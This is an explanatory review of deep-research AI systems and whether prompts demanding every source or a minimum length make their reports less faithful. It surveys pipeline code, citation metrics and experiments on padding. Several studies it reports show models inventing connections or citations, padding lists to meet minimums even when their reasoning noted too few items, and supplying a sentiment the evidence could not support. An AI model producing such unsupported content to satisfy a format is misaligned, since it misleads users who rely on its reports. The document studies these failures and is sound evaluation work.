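# Do instructions to use every source make AI research reports less faithful to their evidence?

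## Research reports and the instruction to use every source

A deep research system is a program, built around a language model, that searches for material on a question, reads it and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google all offer one, and LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes an open-source version. OpenAI advertises models that draw on "hundreds of sources" for a single report. Some developers and users include an exhaustive-use instruction, a line in the prompt that requires every source, or every finding, to appear in the report.

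The instruction to use every source is understandable, because a system that leaves out half of what it read may omit important evidence. But a model that has to include everything may pad the report, link unrelated findings, or make claims that its sources do not support. Whether and how often this happens needs to be tested.

### How a system makes a report

The steps are easiest to follow in published code, such as dzhng/deep-research, a small open-source system on GitHub, and a Python program with the same functions from the Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG). The user types a question and sets the breadth (how many searches to run side by side) and the depth (how many rounds of searching to do). A language model turns the question into search queries. A search service returns pages for each query, and the model condenses them into at most three notes, which the developers call "learnings",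 and some follow-up questions. The follow-up questions feed the next round, at half the breadth. Langfuse (2025), in a walk-through of the dzhng system, gives a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2 as example settings. With these settings, ORKG's code runs four searches, then eight more (two for each of the first four), and finishes with up to 36 notes.

In the last step, the model writes the report from the question and the notes, with nothing else from the research. The program pools the notes in no fixed order and has no field for the page each one came from, so the model works from a few dozen loose statements that it cannot go back and check. Below the report, the code lists the address of every page the searches returned, including pages the model took no notes from. When the pages from one search exceed the length limit (by default 128,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words), the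 code cuts off the end of the text but still lists the pages it cut.

Larger systems divide the work. In LangChain's, a supervisor model splits the question into subtopics and hands each to a separate research agent. Each agent searches, cleans up its findings and returns them with citations, and a single writer model then writes the whole report in one pass. Some systems also make an outline first. LangChain's *open deep research* (2025), an earlier state of the same project, contains a version that drafts a plan of sections for the user to approve, then researches and writes the sections one by one. In Google's product, according to Google Cloud's *Get reports with Deep Research*, the user sees a plan of topics and can revise it before the research starts. Such an outline commits the report to headings before anyone knows what the search will find for them.

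### The instruction in published prompts

The final-report prompt in ORKG's program contains the instruction to use every source almost word for word: "aim for 3 or more pages, include ALL the learnings from research". The README file of the dzhng project, which RepoMind reproduces, similarly tells users that the system compiles all findings and "Includes all sources and references". ORKG's general instructions to the model writing the report warn that mistakes erode the user's trust, but they also permit "high levels of speculation or prediction" as long as the model flags it.

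The same program has a second mode, for short answers, with quite different instructions. The model receives the notes as material "that you can use" and must keep the answer as brief as possible. In the long mode, the model also does some selection, but earlier, when it can take up to three notes from each search. At that point it sees only one search's pages, so it can't judge well what the whole report will need.

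LangChain's developers put their strictest wording in the middle of the process, according to the prompts reprinted in *LangChain 的 open deep research调研*, a post on the Chinese developer site Juejin. The agents that clean up findings must "include ALL of the sources" and preserve verbatim anything even remotely relevant. This is sensible because, according to the prompt, a later model will merge these findings with others and cannot recover a lost source. The writer at the end has a looser instruction, to "include all information that is relevant to the overall research question". This lets the writer leave out irrelevant material, and the source list covers only links that the report refers to.

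An early copy of the prompt file for GPT Researcher, another popular open-source system, is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. It sets "a minimum of 1,200 words" and tells the model to "Write all used source urls at the end of the report". The second instruction requires the model to list the sources it used, but not to use every source. The minimum length puts more pressure on the model than this instruction does. The project's current documentation, GPT Researcher's *Configuration*, keeps a default of 1,200 words and leaves switched off an optional step in which a model curates the sources before writing.

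GPT Researcher's maintainers argue for breadth in the project's README, which advertises reports that aggregate more than 20 sources. They assume that the more sites a program reads, and the more it favors the information that recurs most often, the less likely it is that all of the sites are wrong. This is a fair argument for reading widely, but it is weaker when the sites are not independent, which is often the case. Archonics (2026), a firm that audits prompts, gives the example of a news event that five outlets reported and fifteen others copied. Counting how often a statement recurs would then mostly count copies. Even with independent sites, the argument gives no reason to include everything a system reads in its report.

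Other developers' prompts go further towards including everything or towards leaving things out. A planning prompt on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, contains the line "Pursue information redundancy". A different report prompt, also on Hugging Face, has the rule "If unsure about a citation, OMIT it rather than guess". Some developers do tell models to use every source, but this is one of several practices, and the strength of the instruction depends on a word or two.

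### The terms

In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether the nurses at a certain hospital get enough sleep, and the search finds three pages. The first is a survey that found 40% of the nurses slept less than six hours a night. The second shows that medication errors at the hospital rose last year. The third is a history of the building, which opened in 1962.

A claim is one checkable statement in a report, such as "40% of the nurses sleep under six hours". A report is faithful if it contains only what its sources support, whether or not the sources are right. A claim is factually accurate if it is true. Suppose a survey reports the 40% figure, but the surveyors miscounted and the real figure is 30%. Repeating the 40% figure would be faithful to the survey, even though it is false. If a model wrote "30%" from memory instead, the claim would be accurate, but the report would be unfaithful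 because the survey doesn't support that figure.

Source coverage is the share of the available sources, or of the important ones, that a report uses. A report that draws on the survey alone covers one source in three, but it may well be the best possible report on this question. Padding is material that a writer adds to meet a demand, even though it doesn't help answer the question. "The hospital opened in 1962" is padding, even with a correct citation. An invented connection is a relation between findings (a cause, an agreement, a contrast, a trend) that no source states or supports, such as "Medication errors rose because the nurses slept too little".

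If the prompt requires all three pages, the history of the building can only go in as padding. The error figures could go in honestly as a separate fact, but the paragraph would read much better if a "because" connected them to the rest.

The earlier copy of LangChain's project includes a sample report, on obesity among young adults in the United States, that contains sentences of this sort. Three of its sections repeat the claim that features of the built environment explain 72–90% of the variation in obesity between census tracts. One of the three also opens with the claim that disadvantaged neighborhoods have "up to 90% higher rates" than affluent ones. These are different quantities, and the second doesn't follow from the first. The second 90% looks like a garbled copy of the first, but confirming that would require checking the papers behind it. Another section goes from a finding that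 better walkability improved people's experience of walking by 9.75% to a suggestion that redesigning neighborhoods could reduce obesity. One section also lists a paper on berberine, a plant compound, as a source but never mentions it. The sample is useful only as an illustration, because LangChain published no comparison version written from the same findings under a different instruction.

### Five demands that travel together

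People who want a thorough report tend to ask at once for it to cite every source, include every finding, connect the findings, reach a certain length, and contain a certain number of citations. Each request could cause a different fault.

The easiest way to meet a demand to cite every source is to list them all at the end, as ORKG's program does. Such a list doesn't change the report's claims, but it misleads readers who assume the report relies on every source listed. If every source must be cited in the text, the model has to attach each one to a sentence, and it is likely to attach some to sentences they don't support. Evaluators would measure this as a drop in citation precision, the share of citations that help support their claims.

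A model told to include every finding tends to pad the report, or to repeat itself where several notes overlap. A less obvious risk is that if the note-taking step misread a page, the model writing the report is instructed to include the misreading. In a program like ORKG's, it also doesn't have the page to check the note against.

Developers seldom tell a writer to connect findings so bluntly, and tend to use words like "synthesize" instead. GPT Researcher's *Deep Research* promotes a mode that follows leads, "uncovering connections", and synthesizes findings across all branches of a search. This describes the search, and a connection found that way is worth having. But a writer told to connect unrelated notes will be inclined to invent a connection. Readers and checkers can easily miss the invention, because each half of the sentence that states it may have a sound citation.

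A minimum length can do harm even if the model is free to leave sources out. Archonics points out that a question with sparse sources may not support 1,200 words without padding, and reports seeing GPT Researcher outputs that reached the word count by repeating themselves. This is plausible, but Archonics gives no figures and published the audit to advertise its services. Adding claims from the model's memory to fill the space would damage faithfulness more than repetition. Models also do not always produce the requested length. One GPT Researcher user complained on GitHub of asking for 3,000 to 4,000 words and never getting more than about 1,500.

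Quotas for citations or sources come in many forms. A sample prompt from OpenAI's training site, OpenAI Academy, asks for 8 to 12 bullets with citations, although the same page describes a strong result as "selective and decision-oriented". A research procedure that BrowserAct hosts requires at least five different web domains in its standard mode and caps any single source at a quarter of the total. The cap is a reasonable guard against leaning on one website. But if only four domains hold anything useful, the fifth will be a weak page that the model would otherwise have skipped. And when a quota counts citations and not domains, a model could meet it by inventing references. (A place that the prompt requires and the evidence cannot fill is a forced slot.)

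All five demands are harmless when the evidence is plentiful and all relevant, but not when it is thin or partly irrelevant. A developer who writes the prompt in advance cannot know which kind of evidence the model will get.

### The causal question

Take one model, one question and one set of sources, and change only the instruction. Does the report become less faithful to those sources?

An experimenter could test the instruction by changing only a few words in the prompt of ORKG's program. For each of many questions, they would save one set of notes and send it to the writer model many times with the words "include ALL the learnings from research" and many times without them, keeping the length target, general instructions and settings the same. They would need many runs because a model's output varies, and many questions because some produce more irrelevant notes than others. The program's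 short-answer mode would not be a suitable comparison because it changes the answer's length and format as well as whether the model may leave notes out.

An experimenter would have to report both the number and the share of unsupported claims, and score padding separately, because the share alone can hide a change. Suppose a report written without the instruction makes 40 claims, of which 4 (10%) are unsupported. With the instruction, the report makes 20 more claims, of which 18 are well supported but irrelevant and 2 are invented connections. Now 6 of 60 claims are unsupported, which is still 10%, but the reader has 2 more unsupported claims and 18 irrelevant ones to read.

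No published trial appears to have tested the instruction to use every source on its own in complete reports. The evidence comes from experiments on parts of the instruction, such as quotas, citation demands and length, and from audits of finished reports.

Comparing products is no substitute, because they differ in too many other ways, including the model that writes the report. GPT Researcher's documentation reproduces figures from the company Vectara, as of September 22, 2026. Vectara had each model summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the supplied text, then automatically checked the summaries for unsupported claims. Among the models listed, the share of summaries with at least one such claim ranged from 3.1% for GPT-5.4 nano to 17.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. This almost sixfold difference on a single task could easily hide an effect of the instruction. The maintainers say smaller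 models often do well on this test partly because their summaries add less, which suggests that the amount a model writes may matter too.

The design of the pipeline also changes the reports. In an early version of LangChain's system, several agents wrote sections in parallel and the reports were disjointed. The team fixed this by having one model write the whole report after the research was finished. In commercial products, outsiders may not control the prompt. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT an intermediate model rewrites the user's request into a more detailed prompt before the research model starts work, so someone who types "use every source" cannot be sure what instruction the research model received. Developers who call the research model directly get no such rewriting unless they add it.

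## How claims are checked against their sources

To check whether a report is faithful, evaluators compare each of its claims with its sources. A single report can contain 200 claims, so they usually leave most of this work to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to check citations automatically, for answers about a paragraph long. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the procedure on complete reports from deep research systems.

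### The procedure

The evaluator first splits the report into claims. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim, which is simple, but a sentence may state three facts when its source supports only two. Chen and colleagues use a model to extract each individual statement and the web addresses cited for it, section by section.

Splitting sentences this finely can also hide an error. In the hospital example, the model might split "Medication errors rose because the nurses slept too little" into "medication errors rose" and "the nurses slept too little". The sources may well support both, but the invented causal link between them is never checked. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, guarded against this when they checked model-written reports on data from two phones. They split a compound statement only if the parts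 kept its meaning, and then checked the split separately.

The next step is to decide which claims need a citation. Gao and colleagues treated every sentence as needing one, because they found that almost all the sentences models wrote contained information worth citing. Das and colleagues were slightly more selective, counting 189 required citations in a report of 203 claims. Chen and colleagues avoided the decision by scoring cited claims and all claims separately.

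Then someone has to fetch the cited pages. This is easy in ALCE, because the systems draw on a fixed collection of text cut into 100-word passages. On the open web, it often fails. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to fetch 396,670 addresses that ten search-based models had cited, and retrieved 58.3%. Fetching failed most often on forums and question-and-answer sites, mainly because they block automated visitors, and about a quarter of the failures were PDFs and office documents. The published failure rates exclude all citations whose pages could not be fetched.

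Even if a page loads, it may be too long to check without a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues have a small model summarize each page and give the judge the summary. If the summary leaves out the figure that a claim relies on, the judge will find no support for the claim, even though the full page supports it.

The judge then labels each claim. Chen and colleagues use three labels: supported, contradicted, and insufficient, meaning the cited pages neither support nor contradict the claim. ALCE's judge is a model trained for one task, natural language inference. It reads a passage and decides, yes or no, whether a given sentence follows from it. Neither judge checks whether the source is right.

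In one of ALCE's experiments, the more accurate answers were much less faithful to their citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer "why" and "how" questions from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained 18.6% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 12.0% when ChatGPT wrote from five retrieved passages. But the attached passages fully supported only 15.5% of the sentences, compared with 51.1% when ChatGPT wrote from the retrieved passages. Any system that writes a sentence first and looks for a citation afterwards could have the same problem.

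Finally the evaluator adds up the labels. The totals describe the finished report, and don't show which agent or step introduced a mistake.

### The formulas

Three ratios are in common use:

- Citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support ÷ claims that need a citation
- Citation precision = citations that help support their claim ÷ all citations
- Claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

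ALCE defines the first two exactly. φ(P, s) is 1 if the judge decides that the sentence s follows from the passages P, and 0 if not. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C, the program joins the passages and runs the judge once, so the sentence's recall is φ(C, s). A sentence without citations gets 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over all its sentences.

If a sentence has a recall of 0, each of its citations gets a precision of 0. If the sentence has a recall of 1, a citation c gets a precision of 1 unless it is irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other cited passages can (φ(C without c, s) = 1).

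Suppose a report says "40% of the nurses sleep under six hours, and medication errors rose last year", and cites the survey, the error statistics and the history of the building. Together the three sources support the sentence, so its recall is 1. The history citation is irrelevant because it supports no part of the sentence and the other two sources are enough without it. The survey and the error statistics each support only part of the sentence, but both are needed to support all of it, so both citations count. Precision is therefore 2 out of 3. If two sources each support a sentence fully, both count, because Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize a writer for giving extra evidence.

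Citation precision therefore catches an unnecessary citation added to a sentence, but not a sentence written just to cite a source. For example, "The hospital opened in 1962", with a citation to a history of the hospital, gets a perfect score.

Other papers use different names and slightly different ratios. Chen and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims with at least one citation and call the result "citation faithfulness", which differs from both recall and precision as ALCE defines them. Suppose a report has 20 claims, of which 16 need a citation, 12 have one, and 9 have one that supports them. Its claim groundedness is 9/20 (45%), its citation recall is 9/16 (56%), and its "citation faithfulness" is 9/12 (75%). A score of 75% in one paper and 45% in another may therefore describe equally good reports.

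Chen and colleagues found an equally wide gap in practice when they scored first drafts from four systems on three sets of research questions. "Citation faithfulness" ranged from 63% to 83%, and claim groundedness from 29% to 65%. On one set, OpenAI's o4-mini deep research model scored 63.6% for citation faithfulness but 28.8% for groundedness, because so many of its claims had no citation.

The choice of denominator can determine whether an instruction to cite more appears to help or do harm. Suppose the writer of the imaginary report adds a citation to each of the 8 claims without one, and 3 of the new citations support their claims. Groundedness rises from 45% to 60%, while "citation faithfulness" falls from 75% to 60%.

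### Two reports from ten sources

Suppose a search finds ten sources, six of them relevant to the question. Report A uses the six and makes 12 claims, all relevant, of which 11 are supported. The writer of Report B has to use all ten. Report B repeats everything in Report A, and adds 5 claims that are true and correctly cited but irrelevant, and 3 links between sources that nothing supports. (The numbers are invented.)

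| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Source coverage | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Claims | 12 | 20 |
| Supported claims | 11 (92%) | 16 (80%) |
| Claims both supported and relevant | 11 (92%) | 11 (55%) |

Both reports give the reader the same 11 useful claims. B scores 12 percentage points lower than A on a check of support alone, and would score 37 points lower on a check that also covered relevance. B scores much higher than A on source coverage.

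The whole fall in support comes from the 3 links. The padding raises the score. Without the links, 16 of B's 17 claims would be supported, or 94%, which is higher than A's score.

Gao and colleagues showed an extreme case of this weakness by scoring a fake system that copied the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation scores were almost perfect. ALCE detects this trick with other measures, such as whether the text reads like a human answer and whether it contains the correct facts. Chen and colleagues also score coverage separately, and some of their rubrics subtract points for irrelevant topics. But neither approach checks whether each claim helps answer the question, so five stray facts in a long report would probably not lower its score.

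The links are a harder problem. If the judge wrongly passes all three, 19 of B's 20 claims (95%) count as supported, and B scores higher than A on both support and coverage.

Stricter checks on links between sources can reject sound ones. If one source gives an error rate of 4% for one hospital and another gives 2% for a second, a report can fairly say that the first rate is twice the second, though neither source alone supports this. A judge that reads one source at a time will reject the comparison along with invented links. ALCE joins the passages, which allows for the comparison, but its judge still has to detect cases where the sources support both facts but not the claimed relation between them.

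### How well the judge agrees with people

Gao and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of the same answers. The automatic judge agreed with them 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. One known weakness of the automatic judge is that it could answer only yes or no, while people could also mark a citation as partly supporting a sentence.

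This is good enough to rank systems over a thousand questions, and the automatic and human rankings in ALCE matched, but it isn't good enough to compare two individual reports. A judge that is wrong 15% of the time would mislabel about three of Report B's 20 claims, which is as many as the number of unsupported links in the report.

Automatic and human scores also agree less once a system selects answers by their automatic score. In one version of ALCE, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic recall score. On one set of questions, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score rose only about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

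There is less evidence on how accurately judges check complete reports. Chen and colleagues report at least 95% agreement between their judge and two of the authors on whether a report covered points in a rubric. They give no such figure for the judge that compares claims with cited pages, so their support scores are best read as comparisons between systems.

### Finer scales

A judge with only three labels may have to give the same label to a claim that drops the source's "may" and a claim the source never mentions. Seo and colleagues used five levels to separate such cases. In March and April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They asked the models for accurate, comprehensive answers and set no rules about citations. A judge model then scored 761,495 citations.

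| Score | Label | Relation of the claim to the source | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The source contains the claim | 61.2% |
| 4 | Amplified | The claim is more certain or more general than the source | 7.1% |
| 3 | Contradicted | The source argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2 | Misattributed | The source has related content, but in a different context | 6.1% |
| 1 | Fabricated | The source doesn't contain the claim | 24.5% |

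Seo and colleagues count scores of 1 and 2 as failures, which gives a failure rate of 30.6%. This cutoff is debatable because a citation passes even when its source supports the opposite claim. If only full support counted as a pass, the failure rate would be 38.8%. The cutoff matters more for invented connections than these overall rates indicate, because a real finding with an invented cause added would fit the judge's instructions for "amplified" and so would also pass.

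The word "fabricated" overstates what the test shows, which is that the judge couldn't find the claim in the part of the page it saw, at most 50,000 characters. The claim may still be true, and may even come from another page the model read.

The judge agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.858 against the majority of three annotators on 200 citations chosen to include enough of the rare labels. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because Seo and colleagues had to extract the claims in different ways. Anthropic's and Google's systems return each citation with a block of text. For the other three companies, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, so a citation could fail because of an unrelated neighboring sentence.

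In *LegalCiteTrust*, a benchmark of 72 Chinese legal research tasks, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) score each citation from 0 to 1 on whether the cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the point the report uses it for. They then multiply the three scores. For example, a statute in force scores 1 for existence. If the report leaves out a key condition, the citation scores 0.5 for fidelity, and if the report also applies the statute more broadly than it allows, the citation scores 0.5 for applicability, for a total of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A citation to a law that doesn't exist gets 0 whatever the report says about it. A report's Trust score is the average over its citations.

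The seven systems tested had average Trust scores between 0.72 and 0.91. Farui, a legal product, scored highest, though its reports cited very little and covered far less of the assigned material than the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score can favor reports with few citations. They give a report without citations a Trust score of 1.0 because other parts of their evaluation penalize missing evidence.

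Other evaluators treat a report without citations differently. When Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's system to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the revised reports had no citations, and the system's "citation faithfulness" fell by more than 55 points on every set of questions. Das and colleagues mark a citation score as "not applicable" when a report requires no citations. A system that drops all its sources could therefore get a perfect score, a very low score or no score, depending on the evaluator.

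Li and colleagues also tested whether the finer labels help a model correct its work. They took reports from a Qwen model with legal search tools and had a model revise them. When the feedback identified only citations that did not exist, the average Trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. When it also identified sources the report had misdescribed or misapplied, the score rose to 0.89. However, the reports revised with the full feedback lost some evidence, and their score for how much legal authority they supplied fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The same kind of check supplied the feedback and graded the result, so the gain may be partly inflated, as it was when ALCE's program selected answers by their automatic score.

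The system's grades agreed closely with a human expert's, with an average kappa of 0.82 for the labels and 0.87 for the scores across 837 judgments. But the expert had also led most of the work on the grading rules, so this agreement mainly shows that the system applies those rules consistently.

### Whether more citations mean worse citations

Seo and colleagues found that a smaller share of citations failed the fidelity test in responses with more than 20 citations (28.2%) than in responses with one to five (33.7%). This is some evidence against the idea that using more sources makes reports less faithful. However, the share of citations to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical claim, rose from 22.4% to 31.7%.

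Part of this pattern may come from which models cite a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 checkable citations per response, and 13.1% of them failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, averaged 5.3 and had a similar failure rate of 12.3%. But with more citations per response, Sonnet had at least one failed citation in 62.9% of its responses, compared with 35.6% for Haiku. Perplexity's two models better fit the suspicion that citing more makes each citation less reliable, since the one with fewer citations had a failure rate of 18.0% and the other 34.1%. They also differ in how much they reason before answering, which may explain the gap.

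In the legal benchmark, systems that cited more references tended to score lower on Trust. The rank correlation across nine system settings was −0.92, where −1 would mean that the ranking by number of references exactly reverses the ranking by Trust. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the nine settings are the same Qwen model with different search tools, and the others differ in much more than how many sources they cite.

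The Qwen settings are more informative because the base prompt stayed the same. Adding a search tool for statutes raised the Trust score from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a search tool for court cases as well lowered it to 0.74, while the score for legal authority supplied rose from 0.34 to 0.49. With the case search, the reports cited 146 cases in total, compared with 4 when the model had no search tools. Those cases had an average existence score of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for statutes, so the kind of source mattered as well as the number.

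ALCE includes a small test that varies only the number of documents. With 20 passages instead of 5, GPT-4's citation recall on one set of questions rose from 68.5% to 73.0%, while a ChatGPT model's fell from 76.2% to 73.7%. Both models are from 2023. The prompt asked for a concise answer, so they could ignore passages they didn't need, unlike a model told to use every source.

### All the facts and no valid citations

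Das and colleagues scored the same reports separately for coverage, support and citations, and got conflicting results. They gave three models 2,192 records from a public set of Android phone data and asked each for a forensic report. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, and avoid interpretations it didn't support. The researchers had a list of 27 facts they expected to find in a report.

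| Model | Expected facts included | Claims the evidence supports | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 of 27 | 156 of 203 (77%) | 168 of 189 (89%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 27 of 27 | 175 of 202 (87%) | 145 of 189 (77%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 of 27 | 85 of 142 (60%) | 0 of 135 (0%) |

An evaluation that checked only for the expected facts would have given all three reports full marks, but each report also contained 26 to 56 claims that the evidence did not support.

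The other two columns differ because Das and colleagues compared each claim with all the evidence and judged its citation separately. Most of Llama's claims had support somewhere in the records, but none of its references led to that support. Some invalid references may be less serious than they look, since a reference with the wrong identifier can still point to a real record. Qwen had the best-supported claims and Gemini had the best citations, so the ranking of the models depends on the measure.

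The second phone was meant to test whether the models would report findings without enough evidence. The models received 65 records, mostly technical, and the researchers had decided in advance that none justified a reportable finding. The prompt told the models to state limitations when the evidence was insufficient, but together they still made 65 claims. The researchers set aside 17 that had no factual content. Of the other 48, the evidence supported 8, and 38 had no support. The researchers attribute this to the models often turning technical records into findings, although a file or a timestamp doesn't show who used the phone or why.

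The study is small, with one report per model for each phone. Three authors labeled all the claims. Their first two rounds of labeling agreed on 494 of the 612 claims (81%), and they then settled the rest. But disagreements over borderline claims are very unlikely to explain why 38 of 48 claims were unsupported in reports that should have said there was nothing to report.

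## When the prompt asks for more than the evidence holds

Das and colleagues gave three models a phone with almost nothing on it, but their prompt told the models to state limitations when the evidence was insufficient. Other prompts ask for a set number of items before anyone knows how many the evidence holds. If a prompt asks for k items and the evidence holds only n suitable ones, where k is larger than n, the prompt creates k − n forced slots, which the model has no suitable items to fill.

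A model can respond in three ways. It can report the shortfall, by stopping early or by writing that there is nothing more. It can pad its answer with real text that the prompt didn't ask for. Or it can invent something. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, give an example of the second. They asked Qwen3.5-9B for all the requests in an email, in a format that called for at least three. The email contained only one, for an estimate of how the recipient would divide their time. The model listed that request, then a sentence explaining that the accountants knew the figure would be a guess, and then "Thanks, Alan".

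### How a minimum changes a list

Developers who want answers that another program can read often give the model a schema, which describes the fields the answer must have. A schema can also set a minimum length for a list. Barali and Paudel tested the effect of such minimums using 558 documents, including emails, meeting transcripts, receipts, job ads, medical case reports and passages from novels. Each document held between zero and six items of the kind they asked for.

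The lists of correct answers came from human annotations made for earlier datasets, and Barali and Paudel then cleaned them up under written rules. As a check, each researcher counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the lists. One matched the list's count on 35 documents and the other on 38.

Barali and Paudel ran eight open-weight models (which anyone can download), from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, on every document under eight conditions, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. In most conditions the instruction was the same, such as "List all the requests", and only the schema changed. Sometimes the schema showed a minimum that the model could ignore, and sometimes the software enforced the minimum by preventing the model from ending the list before reaching it. The researchers registered their main comparisons publicly before the full run, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

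| Condition | Lists with too many entries | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum of k in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Minimum of k in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum of k | 90.1% | 8.6% |
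| The same, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

The middle column covers documents with fewer than k items, for k = 3 and 5. The last column also includes documents with more than k items, so a limit such as "up to k" forces some of the omissions.

A minimum that the models could ignore raised the share of lists that were too long by about 20 percentage points. The enforced minimum raised the share far more, mostly because the software didn't let the models stop before they reached the required number.

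The 34.5% in the first row is the models' ordinary rate of listing things that don't belong. To exclude these mistakes, Barali and Paudel looked separately at the documents where a model had listed the right number of entries without being asked for any number. When they added a minimum to the schema, 35.2% of these lists became too long, compared with 5.0% when they added a maximum instead.

This is close to the experiment needed to answer the question about reports, because it uses the same model and the same document and changes only one line of the prompt. The controls also suggest that the forced slots are the cause. When a document already held at least k items, the minimum shortened the list slightly, by 0.15 entries on average. If the models simply wrote more whenever they saw a number, they would have written more here too.

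When the minimum rose from 3 to 5 entries, the models added only some of the extra entries required, 0.61 on average, or about 0.3 for each one. The effect was clear in six of the eight models. The exceptions were the two smallest, one of which often produced answers that the scoring program could not read. Barali and Paudel also ran six larger or newer open-weight models through commercial services, and all six wrote longer lists when the prompt set a minimum.

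The minimum's effect depended heavily on the kind of item. It added 1.54 entries to lists of skills in job ads, but only 0.07 to lists of people in Wikipedia sentences. A likely reason is that a job ad contains many phrases that could pass for skills, while a sentence has few words that could pass for a person's name. Research findings are probably more like skills, since almost any sentence in a source can pass for a finding.

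Over-long lists also became more common when the instruction included a number. Even "up to k", which allows a short list, raised their share to 42.7%. Barali and Paudel point out that these prompts also dropped the words "List all", so the number may not explain the whole difference.

### What goes into the forced slots

When the schema set a minimum number of entries, 62.9% of the extra entries copied or closely paraphrased the document but were not the kind of item requested. Another 29.5% were invented, and nearly all the rest came from splitting one true item in two. A program sorted the entries, and it was least reliable at identifying invented ones. People agreed with its label for only 69% of the entries it called invented. After correcting for this, Barali and Paudel estimated the invented share at 23.4%.

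The program found almost the same share of invented entries among the extras when the prompt gave no number (29.8%). So the minimum made the models add more extras of both kinds, but didn't make each extra much more likely to be invented. Under the enforced minimum, when the models had the most slots to fill, they copied most of the extras from the document and invented only 9.9%.

Checking that each entry occurs in the document removes almost all of the invented entries, but 46.6% of all the extra entries models give when the prompt sets a minimum still pass. The check also rejects about a fifth of the true items, because the models reworded them. Similarly, citation scores for reports miss padding that appears in the cited source.

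With the enforced minimum, the models left out only 8.6% of the true items, about half as many as when the prompt gave no number. Having to keep going evidently led them to find some items they would otherwise have missed. A developer who worries more about omissions than about clutter could reasonably choose an enforced minimum, especially if a person will prune the list. But the minimum that models could ignore made the lists longer without making them more complete.

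### Giving the model a way to stop

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may list fewer items than requested. Barali and Paudel added the line "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." This reduced the share of over-long lists to 31.0%, slightly below the rate when the prompt gave no number. But the models also left out more of the true items, 24.3% instead of 17.0%. Even with the added line, four models accessed through commercial services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2, listed more than they did without a number.

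Letting the models write "N/A" under an enforced minimum cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. In most of the lists they didn't pad, the models used the option as intended. The two smallest models hardly used the option and still padded over 80% of their lists. Ministral 3 14B padded only 24.3%, but it left out 29.4% of the true items, about three times the share it left out without the option.

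Software that checks an answer against a schema often sends a failing answer back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once with every list that fell short of the minimum. When documents had too few items, Qwen3.5-9B padded 10.0% of its lists before it saw the error message and 69.0% afterwards. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 14.0% to 78.3%. Many of the short lists had been correct, and the models padded them after seeing the error message. A research system that checks a draft for missing sources and returns it to the writer would put the model under similar pressure, though nobody has tested this on reports.

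Reasoning before the answer did not reduce padding. When the prompt set a minimum number of items, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81–83% of its lists with reasoning on, compared with 43–47% with it off. The effect varied between models, and Gemma 4 31B padded only slightly more with reasoning on. In nearly nine out of ten of Qwen's padded answers, a keyword search of the reasoning found phrases indicating that the document held too few items. A keyword search is a crude way to read reasoning, but Qwen's padding doesn't seem to come from miscounting.

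### Questions that the evidence cannot answer

Whereas Barali and Paudel's documents usually contained something to copy, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when there is nothing to copy. Usman wrote 40 social media posts with engagement counts (12,400 likes and 870 replies, for example) but no reply text, then asked thirteen models how people were reacting. Each model answered in free text, in a form where every field accepted an answer such as "insufficient evidence", and in a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative reaction. The table gives the share of answers that described a reaction anyway.

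| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the most striking. In free text, it almost always answered that there were no replies to judge by. When the form required a sentiment, it supplied one all 40 times. The post was the same, so the form must have made the difference.

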